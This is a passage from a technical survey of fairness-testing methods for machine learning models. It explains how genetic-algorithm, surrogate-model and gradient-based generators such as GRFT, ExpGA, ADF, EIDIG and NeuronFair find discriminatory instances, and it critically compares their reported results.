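A tester with a limited budget can explore thoroughly around a few instances or briefly around many. Quan and colleagues compared these options with a fixed total of 100,000 local steps. The table shows how many discriminatory instances each generator found.

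| Starting instances | Steps from each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 | 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 | 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 | 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Using 500 starting instances instead of 100 raised the yield by 56% to 61%, because walks become less productive as they get longer. EIDIG found about 154 instances per start in 1,000 steps and about 50 in 200 steps. If the starting instances were similar, the first 200 steps produced one new instance for every four steps, and the remaining 800 produced one for every eight.

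The comparison leaves out the cost of finding the starting instances. Quan and colleagues considered it negligible, since the global phase usually takes about 10 iterations per seed and the local phase 1,000. But the omission favours short walks. Let Y(n) be the average yield of a walk of n steps, and let g be the cost of finding one starting instance, measured in local steps. A budget of B steps then produces about

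B × Y(n) / (n + g)

instances. If g is 0 and every extra step yields less than the one before, the best walk is always the shortest possible. With a positive g, very short walks are wasteful, because most of the budget goes on finding places to start.

On EIDIG's figures, walks of 200 steps keep their advantage over walks of 1,000 until g reaches about 180. In the main experiments by Quan and colleagues, EIDIG found a discriminatory instance from 526 of 1,000 seeds on an ordinary model trained on Adult. It used up to 10 iterations per seed, so each starting instance took at most 19 iterations on average. If a global iteration takes about as much computation as a local step, g is far below 180, and more starting instances are clearly the better choice for such a model.

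The advantage of short walks is less clear for a model that discriminates less. When Quan and colleagues retrained the Adult model on extra copies of the records with the sensitive features flipped, only 66 of 1,000 seeds succeeded. Finding a starting instance then takes up to 150 iterations. At about that number, long and short walks would do equally well if their yields declined at the same rate. Finding starting instances with less computation would make short walks worthwhile again, and GRFT uses a genetic algorithm in its global phase for this purpose.

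## How does a genetic algorithm find discriminatory instances?

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects the fittest, and combines and randomly changes them to make new candidates. In fairness testing, most candidates are not discriminatory at first, so the algorithm needs a fitness function that can rank them before any gets a different decision from its partner.

### Why a difference in probability gives direction

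Comparing the labels of a pair shows only whether they differ. For the invented lender, the labels match for 85 of the 100 combinations of income and savings. For 65 of those 85, they also match at every neighbour one step away, so the comparison gives a search starting there no basis for choosing one step over another.

Suppose the lender instead calculates a probability of repayment,

σ(2i + s + 3g − 14.5),

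and lends when it is above 0.5. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The decisions stay the same, because the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when 2i + s + 3g is at least 15. But every pair now has a gap between its two probabilities:

| 2i + s | Probability, group 0 | Probability, group 1 | Gap | Different decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | No |
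| 8 | 0.0015 | 0.029 | 0.03 | No |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.17 | No |
| 11 | 0.029 | 0.38 | 0.35 | No |
| 13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.17 | No |

An applicant with income 1 and savings 3 has 5 points. Raising the income by 1 increases the gap from 0.001 to 0.01, and lowering it shrinks the gap, so the search moves toward higher incomes. The gap is largest at 13 points, in the middle of the discriminatory band. Above 13 points it shrinks, so a search that starts among rich applicants moves down to the band.

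The size of the gap also doesn't always show whether the two decisions differ. With a cut-off of 0.5, a gap above 0.5 always means different decisions, but a pair with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.45 gets the same decision despite its large gap, and a pair with 0.49 and 0.51 gets different ones. If a model gives gender a lot of weight only for applicants it would refuse anyway, a search that always moves towards a larger gap can get stuck among those applicants. A genetic algorithm is less likely to get stuck than hill climbing because it follows many candidates at once and keeps making random changes.

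The method also depends on the model giving probabilities between 0 and 1. If a decision tree outputs only 0 or 1, the gap between two paired samples is also 0 or 1, which shows only whether their predictions differ.

### GRFT step by step

GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing) uses the genetic algorithm in its global phase and a plain random search in its local phase. Quan and colleagues describe the procedure as follows, with the settings from their experiments.

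1. GRFT sorts the training records into four clusters and takes 1,000 seeds from them.
2. For each seed, it builds a population of 100 samples by changing randomly chosen non-sensitive features of the seed by up to 5 in either direction. It clips any value that leaves its range.
3. It calculates the fitness of all 100 samples and checks whether any are discriminatory. If so, it stores them and ends the global phase for this seed.
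4. Otherwise it selects two parents by tournament. For each parent, it draws three samples at random from the fittest tenth of the population and takes the best of the three.
5. It combines the parents in a crossover, which exchanges some of their feature values.
6. It mutates the result with a probability of 0.5, changing three non-sensitive features by up to 5.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it has replaced every sample except the fittest, then returns to step 3, for up to ten iterations.
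8. In the local phase, it takes up to 1,000 random steps from each stored instance, changing one non-sensitive feature by 1 each time and going back whenever a step fails.

The fitness of a sample x is

fitness(x) = Σₖ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖₁,

where the xₖ are all the partners of x and f gives the model's output probabilities. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

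A miniature version for the lender, with a population of four, shows what crossover adds. The seed has income 1 and savings 3, and the random changes in step 2 produce these four samples:

| Income | Savings | 2i + s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.07 |

None of these samples is discriminatory. The last two have the highest fitness and become parents. Crossover takes the income of 3 from one and the savings of 5 from the other, which gives 11 points and a gap of 0.35. A mutation then raises savings by 1, which brings the total to 12 and makes the sample discriminatory. Crossover works well here because income and savings add to the score separately, so values that are good on their own are also good together. If a high income helped only applicants with low savings, combining the parents could lose the advantage each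 one had.

Crossover may also exchange sensitive features. In an example from Quan and colleagues, it swaps race along with four non-sensitive features. The test remains valid because GRFT creates the partners after crossover.

Summing the gaps over all partners can rank samples in an odd order. Suppose age has nine values, so each sample has eight partners, and two samples both score 0.30. All eight partners of the first score 0.40, so its gaps sum to 0.80. One partner of the second scores 0.49 and the other seven score 0.30, so its gaps sum to 0.19. The first has the higher fitness, even though the second is much closer to a different decision. *ChiGA* (Zhao et al., 2026) instead uses the largest gap between any two values of the sensitive feature, which would rank the second sample higher.

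Step 3 also means that GRFT often skips selection, crossover and mutation. If the first 100 samples include a discriminatory one, the global phase for that seed ends after only random sampling around a record. The genetic operators matter for the harder seeds, where the first 100 samples include no discriminatory one.

### GRFT's results on unrepaired models

Quan and colleagues tested neural networks trained on five datasets, covering sixteen combinations of dataset and sensitive features. GRFT found 358,843 discriminatory instances per combination on average and took 68 seconds. The next best generator, EIDIG, which follows the model's gradient, found 145,420 in about 11,457 seconds, or more than three hours.

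GRFT found the most discriminatory instances in fourteen of the sixteen combinations of dataset and features tested, although the GRFT paper reports that it beat every other generator in all of them. Three generators that use gradients, EIDIG, ADF and NeuronFair, beat it in the other two combinations. For age in the Bank dataset, EIDIG found 257,761 instances and GRFT 138,389. For age and race together in Adult, EIDIG found 324,551 and GRFT 285,600. The project's web page, *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, more accurately describes GRFT as leading "for most combinations".

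The table gives the average for each dataset.

| Dataset | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 176,531 | 194,055 | 175,132 | 476,989 |
| Bank | 236,844 | 257,761 | 198,884 | 138,389 |
| German Credit | 155,459 | 173,648 | 206,401 | 367,765 |
| COMPAS | 192 | 257 | 117 | 372 |
| Law School | 164,114 | 127,641 | 113,128 | 545,584 |

Six of the sixteen combinations use the Adult dataset, so it has a large effect on the overall average. With each dataset weighted equally, GRFT found about twice as many instances as EIDIG, rather than two and a half times as many.

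Adding a sensitive feature can never reduce the number of discriminatory instances to find, yet GRFT found 496,374 for age alone and only 285,600 for age and race together. The same happened in German Credit, where adding gender to age lowered the count from 497,263 to 336,819. These drops must come from the search or its settings.

Quan and colleagues say GRFT is fast because it never calculates a gradient and can process all its seeds in batches, which is difficult for generators that need the gradient of each pair. They did not measure how much each factor contributes.

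GRFT and the gradient-based generators also seem to search different parts of the input space. In a comparison on the Adult dataset, GRFT found 72,729 instances that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair did not find, and only 259 that they also found. Running more than one generator might therefore give a tester broader coverage.

Quan and colleagues also tried GRFT on images and text, where a sensitive feature is not a separate column. For a model that detects smiles in photographs, they changed a person's apparent gender by altering the pixels just enough to change a separate gender classifier's output. GRFT then found 543 instances in 2,879 seconds, or 5.3 seconds per instance, compared with 8.6 for the fastest alternative. The two photographs in each pair differ in whatever the gender classifier responds to, which may not be what a person would recognise as gender, so the result is harder to interpret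 than one from a table.

### Which phase produces the gain?

GRFT's design follows from the budget experiment in which more starting instances and shorter walks raised the yield. Its global phase produces far more starting instances than the gradient-based generators do, because it keeps every discriminatory sample in the population, while they keep at most one per seed. On the Adult model, 1,000 seeds gave GRFT 5,072 starting instances on average, against 526 for EIDIG.

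GRFT and EIDIG also do different amounts of work per iteration. In ten iterations, GRFT can check about a thousand samples per seed, while EIDIG follows a single sample and its partner. It is therefore fairer to compare them over equal running time than over equal numbers of iterations.

To separate the phases, Quan and colleagues combined the global phase of one generator with the local phase of another. They used 1,000 seeds from the Adult dataset, with ten global iterations and 100 local ones.

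| Global phase | Local phase | Instances | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT | 13,079 | 1.79 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 705.82 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,496.92 |
| EIDIG | GRFT | 2,340 | 22.43 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT | 1,944 | 28.58 |

Replacing GRFT's global phase cut the number of discriminatory instances found by more than 80%. Replacing its local phase with gradient-based searches raised the number by 51% to 76%, but the search took hundreds of times as long. So the gradient-based searches find more instances per step, but GRFT's random search makes up for this because each of its steps takes very little time.

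The main experiment used ten times as many local steps as this one and found at least 17 times as many instances for every combination of features in Adult, even though longer walks should bring diminishing returns. The two experiments probably differ in more than the number of steps, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the counts themselves.

On the Bank dataset, GRFT's low-compute steps found fewer discriminatory instances per starting instance than EIDIG's steps did. GRFT started its local phase from 4,229 instances and found 33 in total for each one, while EIDIG started from 576 and found 447 for each. Up to 100 of GRFT's starting instances come from the same seed, so its walks probably cover much of the same ground.

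If every start ran for its full 1,000 steps, GRFT needed more than eight million predictions for Bank, because each step requires at least two predictions. A tester who runs the model in batches on their own machine can make that many quickly, but an outside auditor limited to 1,000 queries per second would need more than two hours.

The experiment does not show how much the genetic operators contribute, because it includes no comparison with a version that samples the same number of neighbours of each seed without selecting and combining them. The best evidence on that point comes from an older generator.

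### ExpGA: choosing the seeds first

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the genetic algorithm later in the search. Its generator, ExpGA, first looks for records in which the sensitive feature influences the prediction. For tabular data it uses LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many small changes to a sample, records how the output responds, and ranks the features by estimated importance.

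ExpGA accepts a record as a seed if the sensitive feature ranks high enough. Fan and colleagues set the limit so that about one record in five qualifies. This gave limits of rank 7 of 13 features for Adult, 9 of 16 for Bank and 14 of 20 for German Credit. A record could therefore be in the top fifth even if its sensitive feature ranked only in the middle, which suggests that these models seldom rely heavily on that feature.

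All the seeds then form a single population, whereas GRFT builds a separate population around each seed. Fitness is the gap between the predicted probabilities of two samples that differ in the sensitive feature, and ExpGA selects samples with probability proportional to their fitness. From a population of three loan applicants with gaps of 0.64, 0.17 and 0.001, ExpGA would choose the first about 79% of the time, the second 21% of the time, and the third almost never. The crossover rate is 0.9, and each non-sensitive feature mutates with a probability of 0.05. After every round, ExpGA stores the new discriminatory samples and continues searching, so the genetic algorithm does what other generators do in their local phase.

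Fan and colleagues gave each generator one hour and repeated the experiment 30 times. These are the numbers of discriminatory instances for gender in Adult:

| Model | Aequitas | Agarwal and colleagues' generator | ADF | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,797 | 871 | 24,974 | 141,049 |
| Random forest | 1,210 | 595 | – | 156,259 |
| SVM | 386 | 0 | – | 145,226 |

ADF needs gradients, which the random forest and the SVM do not provide. ExpGA needs only predicted probabilities and worked about equally well on all three models. Across all models and datasets, 49% of the samples it tested were discriminatory. Its lead over ADF was smaller in other comparisons, such as for age in Adult, where it found 29,467 discriminatory instances in the neural network and ADF found 21,795.

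When random exploration from the same seeds replaced ExpGA's genetic algorithm, the share of discriminatory samples never exceeded 6%, and each instance took about six times as long to find. Much of ExpGA's yield therefore comes from selection by fitness rather than from good seeds alone.

Quan and colleagues tested the same generator, ExpGA, and obtained very different results. It found fewer than 14,000 instances per combination on average, about a tenth of ADF's number. For race in Adult it found 33, compared with 30,171 in Fan and colleagues' experiments. For gender in German Credit it found none, compared with 65,009. Both teams tested neural networks trained on the same datasets.

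ExpGA ran for about six hours on average in the later experiments and for one hour in the earlier ones, so different time limits do not explain the disagreement. Quan and colleagues attribute its low yield to a shortage of good seeds. Whatever the cause, a generator's score evidently depends a great deal on who sets it up and which trained network they use, so a ranking from a single paper deserves some caution.

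LIME has to query the model many times for each explanation, so later work has tried to avoid it. *ChiGA* replaces it with a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two variables are related, run once for each feature against the model's predictions. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* presents a generator that uses decision trees instead of a genetic algorithm and was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA in the paper's experiments.

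### Searching for variety as well

Selection by fitness tends to make the samples in a population more alike, because the fittest samples have the most offspring. A tester who wants many different instances may instead get many near-copies.

GRFT limits the problem by starting a new search from each seed. Fan and colleagues checked for it in ExpGA by plotting a sample of 1,000 of its instances in two dimensions. These instances covered a larger area than those of the other three generators, though a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of the information in 13 or more features.

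In *Cobweb*, Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) make variety part of the goal. Their black-box generator first spreads its population as evenly as possible over the input space by maximising the distances between samples. It then optimises both how strongly a sample discriminates and how sparsely populated its surroundings are. The second objective pushes the search into regions it has not yet explored.

With two objectives, there is often no single best candidate. Suppose one sample has a gap of 0.64 and many close neighbours in the population, while another has a gap of 0.55 and no close neighbours. Neither is better on both objectives, so multi-objective searches usually keep both and discard only dominated candidates. A candidate is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

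Guo and colleagues tested Cobweb on seven tabular datasets with fixed numbers of queries, and report average gains of about 1.6 times in effectiveness and 2.9 times in efficiency over earlier generators. Cobweb also scored higher on three measures of diversity. Limiting queries is a stricter test than limiting iterations, because a generator cannot gain an advantage by checking more samples in each round.

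### When the model predicts a number

For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a waiting time, Aequitas counts every pair whose outputs differ by more than a threshold. But with a threshold of 10 minutes, a difference of 11 minutes counts the same as one of 45.

Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2022), in *Search-based fairness testing for regression-based machine learning systems*, look for the worst case instead. They define a model's fairness degree as

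D = max |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs that differ only in the sensitive feature. A higher value means a less fair model. The fitness of a sample is simply the gap in its own pair, and the search tries to make one gap as large as possible. It no longer matters how many instances the search finds.

The paper's generator, SBFT, is a genetic algorithm with a population of 100. It produces two children at a time and mutates them differently. The first can receive new values from anywhere in a feature's range, which helps the search explore. The second receives only values between those of its parents, which keeps it close to what already works. SBFT also adds random samples in every round, because early trials often got stuck, and it tries steps of 1 around the best sample found so far.

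Perera and colleagues applied search-based fairness testing (SBFT) to models that predict how long patients will wait in the emergency departments of 12 hospitals. One of the sensitive features, country of birth, has 293 values, so testing every version of a single patient takes 293 predictions. SBFT compares only two countries at a time. Half the time it uses the two countries that produced the largest gap in predicted waits so far, and otherwise it draws two at random. There are 42,778 possible pairs of countries, so reusing a revealing pair saves much searching. But a patient's fitness depends partly on which countries SBFT happens to compare, so it may discard a promising patient after an uninformative draw.

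The next table shows the results for country of birth after two hours. The numbers of patients are averages over the hospitals, and the gaps are for the hospital the paper discusses in most detail. For the generator by Agarwal and colleagues, the first number is also an average over the other sensitive features.

| Generator | Patients tested | Largest gap found (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| SBFT | 14,455 | 44.9 |
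| Random testing | 14,341 | 29.5 |
| Themis | 96 | 22.4 |
| Aequitas | 100 | 21.3 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' generator | 8 | 6.9 |

Aequitas tried all 293 countries for each of its 100 patients, which took 29,300 predictions. SBFT used nearly as many, about 28,900, to test 14,455 patients. The generator by Agarwal and colleagues tested only eight patients because it relies on LIME, which by default runs the model on 5,000 variants for each explanation.

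Random testing compared almost as many patients as SBFT, so the 15-minute difference between their results is a fair estimate of what the genetic search added. Perera and colleagues report an improvement of up to 111% over the best existing approaches. That figure is SBFT's improvement over Aequitas at this hospital, where its improvement over random testing was 52%.

SBFT found significantly larger gaps than every other generator, with large effect sizes, at ten of the 12 hospitals for country of birth, seven for Indigenous status and ten for gender. Some of these differences are too small to matter. For gender, the typical results of SBFT, Aequitas, Themis and random testing were within a hundredth of a minute of each other at five hospitals. Gender has only four values, so even random testing found a gap almost as large as the largest one SBFT found. The genetic algorithm was most useful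 for country of birth, which has hundreds of values.

A search can only give a lower bound on D, since a larger gap may exist among pairs it did not test. D also depends on a single pair, so one patient with an implausible combination of features can determine the score for a whole hospital, whereas a count of discriminatory instances would hardly change.

### FairTest: fairness among several agents

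*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) applies a genetic search to systems trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to perform a task together. Each agent collects its own rewards, but training maximises the team's total, which can be high even when one agent gets almost nothing.

FairTest does not use pairs. There is no sensitive feature to change and no partner to compare with. A candidate is an episode, one complete run of the task, and the test looks at how evenly the rewards fall among the N agents. Wang and Xie measure this with Jain's fairness index,

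J = (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i. The index is 1 if all agents receive the same and 1/N if one agent receives everything. With three agents and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. An episode counts as a fairness failure if its index is at or below a threshold, which Wang and Xie set at 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the task.

Such a failure is weaker evidence of discrimination than a discriminatory pair. In one of the tasks, the agents differ in ability, and an uneven result may come from that difference or from an unlucky starting position. A test closer to the paired method would swap two agents' positions and check whether their rewards swap too.

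The search tries to minimise three fitness functions:

- The first is the fairness index of the episode, which is known only after running it.
- The second is the probability that the episode is fair, as predicted by a random forest. Wang and Xie train the forest beforehand on episodes with known results, using the agents' rewards and a simplified record of the situations they were in.
- The third measures how sure the agents were of their decisions. For each decision, it adds up the squared probabilities of the possible actions, then averages over the episode. Two equally likely actions give 0.5, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82. Low values mark episodes in which a small disturbance could have changed what an agent did.

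Mutation returns to a random moment in an episode, slightly shifts the agents' positions and speeds, and reruns the rest. Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a moment when both teams are in a similar situation. The joined episode may be impossible, so FairTest scores it with the second and third functions during the search and runs it only afterwards. A filter keeps only the more promising episodes, chosen mainly from the Pareto front of those two functions.

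Wang and Xie tested three tasks, each with three agents, and two training methods: IQL, in which the agents learn independently, and QMIX, in which they train together. The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs. GMT is a generator that produces unusual starting situations.

| Task | Training | Best other method | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | IQL | 546 (GMT) | 1,127 |
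| Covering landmarks | QMIX | 736 (GMT) | 1,055 |
| Collecting food | IQL | 6,576 (GMT) | 20,592 |
| Collecting food | QMIX | 6,369 (GMT) | 19,403 |
| Chasing prey | IQL | 883 (random) | 4,523 |
| Chasing prey | QMIX | 433 (random) | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every row, but the budgets may not have been equal. Wang and Xie give every method 18,000 episodes per run and count a failure only after running the episode, yet FairTest has more than 18,000 failures in both food-collecting rows.

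Judging by the description of the search, one reason may be that the stated 18,000 episodes leave out the random candidates. Each of the three rounds begins by running 7,500 of them, or 22,500 episodes in total. Counting only the populations that FairTest keeps gives 18,000 (1,500 episodes, four times per round, for three rounds), and including the random candidates would bring the total to about 40,500. If GMT could run that many episodes and kept finding failures at the same rate, it would overtake FairTest on the landmark task, with about 1,230 and 1,660 failures. FairTest would still lead on the other two tasks.

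Wang and Xie also tested the method on the prey-chasing task with parts removed. Without any fitness function or filter, the search found 908 failures for the agents trained with IQL. Adding all three fitness functions raised this to 1,046, and adding the filter raised it to 4,523. For QMIX, the figures were 441, 469 and 1,931. The fitness functions therefore helped little when guiding selection, and most of the gain came when FairTest used two of them to filter a large pool of candidates. If the budget doesn't count the 7,500 candidates per round, part of that gain may come from running more episodes.

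## How can a surrogate model or gradients direct the search?

A genetic algorithm evaluates a change to an input only by making it and running the model again. Other generators choose promising changes beforehand. Some train a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the tested one, and use it to predict where the decision will change. Others use the tested model's gradient.

### Negating one condition on a path

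The guided generator that Agarwal and colleagues compared with Themis in 2018 uses a decision tree as its surrogate. Later papers call it Symbolic Generation (SG). The conference version of the work is *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). SG adapts symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. When a program runs, it passes through branches such as "if z > 0", and the conditions that held along the way form a path. A tester can keep the first few conditions, negate the next one, and have a solver find an input that satisfies the new set. That input takes a different path, so the tester avoids running many inputs that behave alike.

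A neural network has no readable branches of this kind, so SG instead fits a small decision tree to the results that LIME collects around a sample. SG treats the sample's route through the tree as the path and assigns a confidence value to each condition on it.

Take the invented lender, which approves a loan if 2i + s + 3g is at least 15, and suppose SG starts with an applicant from group 0 who has income 5 and savings 7. The lender approves this applicant. Suppose the local tree gives the path

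income > 3 and savings > 4 → approved.

SG works down the path. It first negates "income > 3" and drops the conditions below it, which leaves only "income ≤ 3". Then it keeps "income > 3" and negates the second condition, which gives "income > 3 and savings ≤ 4". For this second set, the solver might return an applicant with income 4 and savings 4. This applicant has 12 points, so the lender refuses the version from group 0 and approves the one from group 1, which makes the applicant a discriminatory instance.

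The solver could also have returned income 9 and savings 0, which is not discriminatory. Of the 30 combinations that satisfy the second set of conditions, 8 (27%) are discriminatory. For "income ≤ 3", 5 of 40 (12.5%) are, which is slightly worse than a random draw from the whole grid. Negating a condition moves the search to a different region, but the method does not make the solver choose a point near the decision boundary.

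After finding a discriminatory instance, SG instead negates a condition with low confidence and keeps all the others. For example, if the lender's form also recorded the last digit of the applicant's phone number, a condition on that digit would have little to do with the decision. Negating it would give a new applicant with income and savings in the same ranges, who is therefore likely to be a discriminatory instance too. Agarwal and colleagues call this directed search, and they call the version that negates high-confidence conditions undirected search. SG keeps its candidates in a queue, with those from directed search first, then records from the training data, then those from undirected search.

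In 2018 tests on logistic regression models for eight datasets, SG produced 3.72 times more successful test cases than Themis, and its success rate was 4.7 times as high. Nearly all of SG's success came from directed search. Undirected search, the part most like symbolic execution, produced only 150 of about 12,000 samples, and four of those were discriminatory. When Agarwal and colleagues switched off directed search for four of the benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 43.9% to 25.2%. The rate only fell from 80% to 78% on a car rental dataset, but the average for the other three fell from about 32% to 7%.

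### Sampling paths from approximating trees

SG needs a new tree and a new round of LIME queries for every sample it processes. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) presents AFT, a generator that also approximates the model with decision trees but creates test cases by sampling paths from them. AFT needs no access to the model's internals.

Trees are convenient for this purpose because each path describes a box of feature values. Suppose a rough tree for the lender contains these two paths:

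- group 0, income ≤ 5, savings ≤ 4 → refused;
- group 1, income > 3, savings > 1 → approved.

The boxes overlap where income is 4 or 5 and savings are 2, 3 or 4. The tree predicts that every applicant in the overlap would get a different decision if their group changed. The lender actually discriminates in four of these six combinations, compared with 15 of 100 on the whole grid. The tree is wrong about the other two. Such errors waste attempts but cannot create false instances, because a generator counts an instance only after running the tested model on both samples.

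AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA and its instances were 1.16 times as diverse, so most of the improvement was in speed. LIMI, the generator in *Latent Imitator*, uses an approximation of the model's decision boundary as its surrogate instead of a tree.

### Using the gradients of two samples

A neural network's gradient can be calculated exactly, so no surrogate is needed to show which changes matter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a toy network in which an input reaches the output by two routes. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5 along one route, and 1.0 and 0.2 along the other. Raising the input by 1 therefore raises the output by 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. In a larger network, the backpropagation algorithm calculates this number for every feature in a single backward pass.

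Researchers had already used gradients for adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly to make a network misclassify it. Attacking one sample is not enough for fairness testing. If a sample and its partner get similar outputs, pushing the sample across the decision boundary will probably push its partner across too, and their labels will still match. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), which therefore uses the gradients of both samples.

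In the global phase, ADF takes a record x and the partner x′ whose output differs most from it. It then calculates the gradient of the loss J for each. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it rises as the network becomes less confident in a given label. For each non-sensitive feature a, ADF chooses the step

- sign(∂J(x)/∂a), if this has the same sign as ∂J(x′)/∂a;
- 0, if the signs differ.

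It applies the steps to both samples, clips any value outside its range, and repeats this until the labels differ, up to ten times.

The lender with probabilities refuses both versions of an applicant with income 3 and savings 2, and raising either feature raises both probabilities of approval. ADF therefore raises both features by 1, to income 4 and savings 3. This gives 11 points before group is counted, so the lender still refuses both versions. The next step gives income 5 and savings 4, or 14 points before group is counted, and the lender approves only the version from group 1.

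The rule moves both samples towards the boundary, but it doesn't ensure that the gap between their outputs grows. Whether the gap grows depends on which of the two gradients is larger, and ADF compares only their signs. The method relies on the two samples reaching the boundary at different steps, so it starts with the partner whose output differs most from the sample's.

In the local phase, ADF uses the gradient for the opposite purpose. The pair already has different labels, and the aim is to keep them different, so ADF prefers features that hardly affect the output. It chooses feature a with a probability proportional to

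1 / (|∂J(x)/∂a| + |∂J(x′)/∂a|)

and then raises or lowers it by 1 at random. In the worked example from the Adult dataset, working hours had a 61% chance of selection and most other features had less than 8%. Income matters twice as much as savings to the lender, so ADF would change savings two thirds of the time. Averaged over the lender's discriminatory band, away from the edges of the grid, 56% of its steps would lead to another discriminatory sample, compared with 50% if it chose the two features equally often.

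### Where ADF's gain came from

The 2020 paper reported that ADF explored nine times as much of the search space as earlier methods, found 25 times as many discriminatory instances, and took between half and a seventh of the time. In the journal version by Zhang and colleagues, the tested models were six-layer neural networks, and each generator had up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local steps from each instance found in the global phase. German Credit had 600 seeds because the dataset is small.

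| Dataset and feature | Starting instances, Aequitas | Starting instances, ADF | Total, Aequitas | Total, ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 |
| Adult, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 |
| Adult, gender | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 |
| German Credit, gender | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 |

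The 25-fold gain is an average of ratios that range from 6 to 43. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of it to duplicates, because Aequitas uses the same probabilities for every input and often repeats samples. The table suggests that starting instances mattered more, since ADF had about nine times as many as Aequitas on average, and each one led to about three times as many discriminatory samples.

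ADF also had the advantage of starting from records rather than random samples. But SG used the same records in this comparison and found only 54 starting instances for gender in Adult, so the choice of seeds does not explain all of ADF's lead.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ADF and SG for 500 seconds each. ADF found about 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances, but the share of samples that were discriminatory was almost the same, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG. Over a whole run, using the gradient was much faster than using the decision tree but hardly better at picking samples. Some of the difference in speed may come from the implementation, since the original SG code was not public and Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version.

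### Calculating gradients less often

EIDIG (2021) keeps ADF's two phases but changes how it obtains and uses gradients. Wang and colleagues, who built their generator MAFT on EIDIG, describe the differences.

EIDIG uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss, which saves some computation. For a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, J = −log p, where p is the probability of the label. The two gradients are then related by

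∇J = −∇p / p.

Because p is positive, the two gradients always point in opposite directions. EIDIG accounts for this by stepping against the gradient of the output, so a single step would change the same features in the same directions as ADF.

In the global phase, EIDIG adds momentum by keeping half of the accumulated gradient from the previous step and adding the new one. Suppose a feature's gradient is 0.4 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. ADF would reverse direction, but EIDIG calculates 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 and continues the same way. This helps the search get past small dips where it might otherwise turn back.

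In the local phase, successive samples differ by only one small step, so their gradients are usually similar. EIDIG therefore reuses its selection probabilities for several steps, five in the standard setting, before recalculating them.

Zhang and Zhang reported that EIDIG found 19.11% more instances than the best earlier method, with a speed-up of 121.49%. Wang and colleagues tested ADF and EIDIG on 14 combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. EIDIG was again much faster, but there was no statistically significant difference in the number of instances the two found.

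### Following the neurons that respond to the sensitive feature

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines the neurons inside the network, whereas ADF and EIDIG start from its final output. It runs the network on many pairs of inputs that differ only in the sensitive feature and measures how much each neuron's activation changes, on average, within a pair. Largely the same neurons reacted strongly from pair to pair, and setting them to zero reduced discrimination.

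NeuronFair picks the layer whose activations change most overall. The "biased neurons" are those in this layer whose average change exceeds a threshold. The generator then searches for samples that increase the difference in these neurons' activations between the two members of a pair. It also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons, redrawn at intervals, so that the search doesn't always move in the same direction.

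Working from an inner layer helps because a gradient can shrink at every layer it passes through on the way back to the input. For the Adult model, NeuronFair used the second hidden layer, so its gradients passed through only two layers. NeuronFair also adds the two samples' gradients and follows the sign of the sum, so a feature can change even when the two gradients for it have opposite signs.

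Zheng and colleagues report that NeuronFair found 5.84 times as many discriminatory instances as earlier methods on average across five tabular datasets, with a speed-up of 534.56%. Weak competitors inflate both figures. The speed-up is an average over four generators, and most of it comes from SG, which took about 18 times as long as NeuronFair. Compared with EIDIG, the strongest of the four, NeuronFair was 26% faster and found about 1.4 times as many instances in total, though it found fewer for race in COMPAS (11,232 against 13,451). In the 2025 comparison by Quan and colleagues, NeuronFair found fewer instances on average than EIDIG on four of five datasets.

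Zheng and colleagues attribute NeuronFair's success to the share of biased neurons that its instances activate. For gender in Adult, a sample of its instances activated all 24 biased neurons, while ADF's activated 15 and EIDIG's 18. But NeuronFair's search targets these neurons, so it should score well on this measure even if they had little to do with discrimination. The experiment that sets them to zero is better evidence that they matter.

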